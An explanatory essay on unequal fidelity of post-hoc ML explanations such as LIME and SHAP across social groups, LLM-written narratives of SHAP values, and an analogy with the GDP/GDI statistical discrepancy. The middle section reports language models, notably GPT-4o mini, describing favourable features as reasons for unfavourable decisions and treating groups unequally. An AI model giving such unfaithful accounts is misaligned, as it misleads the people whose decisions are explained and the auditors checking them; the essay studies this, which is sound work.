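Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 50% of women. Explanations that imply a 60% approval rate for both groups are off by an average of −10 points for men and +10 for women, so they hide the model's 20-point gap. If software adjusts every explanation to match the model's prediction, the implied approval rates will match the model's and show the gap, whatever reasons the explanations give.

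Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the differences by giving LIME's worst errors more weight in a second round of training. When the model was a neural network, this helped on three of the four datasets but did not remove the differences. They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations with an average fidelity of 85%. Larger differences in fidelity between men and women led to larger differences in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that unequal explanations could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. This figure is speculative because the simulation's assumptions about human behavior come from a study of a different task.

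*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) investigates possible causes of unequal explanation quality: small samples, omitted variables, and shifts in the data or in how the features relate to the outcome. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats unequal explanation quality as a fairness problem in its own right. It cites a 2020 study in which SHAP and LIME had significantly lower fidelity for minority patients, so the people most exposed to unfair predictions may also get the least reliable explanations.

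*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on text, using five existing language models, versions of two of them trained from scratch, and seven measures of explanation quality. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female texts, and 54.8% showed one of considerable size. Chance alone would produce significant differences in about 5%. Additivity did not prevent these differences. They were considerable in 49% of combinations for Integrated Gradients and 59% for SHAP, close to the lowest and highest shares for any method.

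The differences persisted in models trained only on pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the problem. I think the evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the measures can also reflect how the model behaves when words are missing.

Suppose a model has to identify the gender in a sentence and is certain of the correct answer for both sentences in a pair, one male and one female. Without the gendered words, it gives "male" a probability of 0.7. Removing those words therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.3 for the male sentence and by 0.7 for the female one. A test that removes the words an explanation marks as important would score the female explanation higher, even if both explanations identified exactly the right words. Dhaini and colleagues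 also found that which gender scored higher on faithfulness measures often depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

### Correct numbers, wrong explanations in words

Companies can also introduce unequal errors when they turn attributions into text. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP values for people with unfavorable predictions, 100 from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. They asked the models to explain each decision in plain language, then checked the text against the SHAP values.

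Faithfulness differed significantly between social groups in 19 cases. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models. Smaller models often described a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision, apparently because that sounded more plausible.

In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Because 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had this much experience, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

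A similar difference affected younger employees. Telling the language model that they were older only changed its accuracy from 34% to 32%. The errors came from the values of other features, so hiding age or gender from the language model would not have prevented them.

The SHAP values were exact, and GPT-4o mini stated the overall predicted probability correctly in every explanation. An auditor who checked only the attributions' sum and the probability in the text would have missed the problem.

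The more faithful models also treated groups unequally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race had played no part more often for non-white law school applicants than for white ones. These statements took up part of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the researchers disclosed race and 28.0% when they withheld it.

### Publishing a discrepancy or balancing it away

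National statistical agencies face the same choice between showing a gap and removing it. They can measure a country's output by adding up either spending on final goods and services, which gives gross domestic product (GDP), or the income earned from producing them, which gives gross domestic income (GDI). The two are equal in principle, but agencies estimate them from largely separate and incomplete data, and the difference between the estimates is called the *statistical discrepancy*.

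The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the statistical discrepancy between GDP and gross domestic income (GDI) as a separate line, like a residual term. As of April 2026, the discrepancy in BEA's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP* was 0.2% in 2021, 0.0% in 2022, 1.2% in 2023, 1.0% in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. The difference in growth rates can be larger. For the third quarter of 2025, BEA reported annualized growth of 4.4% in real GDP but only 2.4% in real GDI, along with their average, 3.4%. A reader who saw only the average would not know how much the two measures differed.

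*The Role of Profits and Income in the Statistical Discrepancy* (Rassier 2011), a BEA staff paper, explains the reasons for each practice. International guidelines allow an agency to publish the discrepancy so that users get some idea of how reliable the data are. The agency usually attaches it to the measure it trusts less. BEA chooses GDI because the data on profits come partly from tax and company accounts, which arrive later and don't follow the definitions economists use.

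The guidelines also allow an agency to look for the likely errors and correct the figures until the two measures agree. This can make the figures more accurate if the agency knows where the errors are. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) revises its estimates this way each year, using tables that compare the supply of each product with its use. The IMF's *Editing Procedures*, a chapter on quarterly accounts, recommends such tables for resolving discrepancies at a detailed level. They show a separate balance for each product, which gives statisticians much more information than a single gap between the two measures.

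Users of balanced figures can still learn something about the figures' reliability from later revisions. According to the ONS, its first estimate of quarterly GDP growth differs from the estimate three years later by an average of 0.28 percentage points, up or down, and the fuller estimate in the quarterly national accounts differs by 0.24 points. But revisions don't show how far apart the original measures were.

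Some economists disagree with BEA's approach. Rassier describes a proposal in one study to distribute the discrepancy over the components of both measures, and proposals in others to combine GDP and GDI, with different weights. BEA has also studied how to distribute the discrepancy according to the reliability of the underlying data, which is similar to weighting by variance.

Rassier also warns against BEA calculating profits as GDP minus all other incomes. The two measures would then always agree, but profits would include every error in the other figures. The same would happen if software calculated the attribution for income as the target total minus the attributions for debt and history.

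Users can look for patterns in a published discrepancy. In quarterly US data from DBnomics' *Statistical discrepancy (line 24)*, the discrepancy was negative in every first quarter from 2018 to 2024 and positive in every second quarter. In 2024 it was −$248 billion, +$170 billion, +$198 billion and +$30 billion. These figures average +$38 billion, but their average absolute value is $161 billion. The regular pattern suggests that the two measures differ in timing, and users could not have seen it if BEA had spread the discrepancy over the components each quarter.

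The discrepancy still shows only the net error, so the 0.0% for 2022 doesn't prove that either measure was right.

I think the case for balancing is much weaker for attributions than for national accounts. Statisticians who balance national accounts investigate where the errors probably are, while software that scales a list of attributions or adds an equal share of the residual to each one does not. Publishing the residual also takes almost no extra computation.

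### What a report on attributions needs to include

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attributions. It is their own proposal and not an established standard. It asks authors to report:

1. the model and the output they explain
2. what counts as a feature, and any changes to the attributions for display
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be missing
5. the path or sampling design
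6. which axioms the method satisfies, such as additivity
7. the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
8. whether the attributions change when the researchers randomize the model or its training labels
9. at least one measure of fidelity and one of stability
10. known ways in which the method could fail in this setting

No item calls for reporting the raw sum, the gap or any adjustment that closed it. The second item, on whether authors normalized the attributions before displaying them, covers some adjustments, but software may have made its correction earlier without the authors noticing. The seventh item might lead authors to report a gap caused by too few samples, but not one caused by a missing interaction.

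The sixth item could be misleading, because the lender in the example could truthfully state that its published attributions are additive. The lender would also have no sampling error to report, since its calculation involves no sampling. The ninth item might reveal the poor explanations for group 2, but the checklist doesn't require results by group.

Five more pieces of information would let an auditor see what the adjustment did. For the lender's two typical applicants, they would be:

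| Information | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 57 | 45 |
| Gap | 3 | 30 |
| Method of adjustment | Proportional scaling | Proportional scaling |
| Weights for income, debt and history | 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.67, −0.56, 0.89 |
| Unused check: debt's actual effect, with published value in brackets | 14 (14.7) | −25 (−41.7) |

The last row requires one extra run of the model, with debt reset to its baseline value. The lender did not use this run in the adjustment. For a trained explainer, the report should also include whether the developers applied the adjustment during training, because a raw gap means less if they did.

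A lender that explains thousands of decisions could report the average size of the gap and the results of the unused check for each group, so that an auditor wouldn't have to read a table for every decision. In the example, this would reveal the difference that scaling hid.

People can also manipulate explanations and still have them add up correctly. An auditor therefore needs enough access to recompute some of the raw attributions and run the unused check independently.
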